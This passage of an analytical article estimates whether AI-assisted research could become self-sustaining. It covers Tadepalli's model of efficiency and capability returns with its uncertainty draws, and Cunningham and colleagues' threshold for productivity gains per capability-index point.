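efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of effort

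capability returns = k · s · growth of time horizon / ((1 − σ) · growth of effort)

He measures effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which grows at 0.86 a year with continuous compounding. Efficiency grows at 0.92 a year, which gives returns of 1.07.

The capability formula turns METR's time horizons into a share of research work. Time horizons have been growing at 1.93 a year, and the part that comes from software rather than compute, s, is 0.46. The number k, which describes how work is divided between short and long tasks, is 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the working hours that only people could do before. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61. These values give capability returns of 3.45.

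To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of inputs from ranges based on published estimates. The 95 percent interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. The median for capability is only 2.01, because the ranges for k and σ extend mostly below his central values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent.

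Tadepalli's 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the evidence. Other reasonable ranges would give a different share, so he warns against reading the figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws.

The central estimate of 1.07 is also so close to 1 that the acceleration would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend for years. If λ is 1 and r is 1.07, each doubling takes about 96 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would take about 51 doublings, or more than seven years, to become ten times as fast. By then efficiency would have risen by 15 orders of magnitude, near the top of the range that Forethought assumes is possible.

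The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of data. Tadepalli's figure for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on the falling price of running models and the rest on three studies of training. The table shows efficiency returns under some of the alternatives he lists. Growth rates are yearly, with continuous compounding.

| Choice of data | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effort | Efficiency returns |
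|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's central estimate | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Only the price of running models | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| Only training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Experiment compute counted as effort | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research staff across the whole sector | 0.92 | 0.21 | 4.4 |

The last row shows how much the estimate of r depends on who counts as a researcher. Staff across the sector grew by 23 percent a year, far more slowly than at the leading companies. If open research produced much of the measured gain, the slower figure is closer to the true growth in researchers, and r is much higher. The third row shows the opposite risk. If most of the gains needed growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found for training, almost none of them would continue once the number of chips stopped growing.

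Better data on the rate of efficiency progress would help most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the draws from the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those from the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, which Whitfill and Wu's results suggest could be the tightest limit. It also assumes that AI never takes over every research task, and treats AI that outperforms every human at a task as only a gain in efficiency. Leaving out compute makes an explosion look more likely than it should, while the other two assumptions may make it look less likely.

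### How much research a better model adds

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from the other end, by asking how much a more capable model has to help researchers before progress sustains itself. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort from a better model × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They set r, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging by past models, multiplying effective compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points to the index. Better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute, so each point takes about 1/6.5, or 15 percent, more efficiency.

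With an r of 1, raising efficiency by 15 percent takes about 15 percent more cumulative research. So if each one-point gain in a model's score makes research more than 15 percent more productive, each point arrives sooner than the last, even with no more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been about 9 percent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that a later model made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent a point. Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

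Even the 9 percent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. Research also depends on compute, so making people four times as productive does not produce four times as much research. If labour accounts for a third of research inputs, quadrupling its productivity raises research output only about 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had each added 3 percent and the last eight had each added 15 percent, the total would still be close to fourfold, and the most recent models would already be at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be growing, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun but could begin soon. Chan and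 colleagues agree that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

The return to research may be changing too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, r is now below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 percent, unless efficiency gains have sped up by as much.

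A gain below the threshold still speeds up long-run growth. If r is 1 and the gain is 9 percent a point, every 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.59 percent to research effort (0.09 × 6.5). That extra effort raises efficiency further, which adds more effort, and so on. Together, these rounds make long-run growth 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4 times, as fast as growth in human effort and compute alone would make it. At 3 percent a point, the factor is about 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues' numbers are therefore consistent with a faster steady trend for as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips. If they stopped, growth would slowly fade.

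This factor rises steeply near the threshold. It would be about 4.5 at a gain of 12 percent a point and about 11 at 14 percent. A modest improvement in how much AI helps researchers could therefore cause a large change in the pace of progress, even if the feedback never became strong enough to sustain itself. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace in October 2026 is consistent with a gain of 8 or 9 percent a point, but also with a temporary burst, because a few new agents that can solve harder problems would also raise the pace for a while.

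The calculation also holds compute fixed, but companies are adding more. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, which improve AI further. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors fund most of their spending. A fall in investment could therefore slow progress by slowing the growth of chips and staff, even if AI's own contribution to research were still rising.
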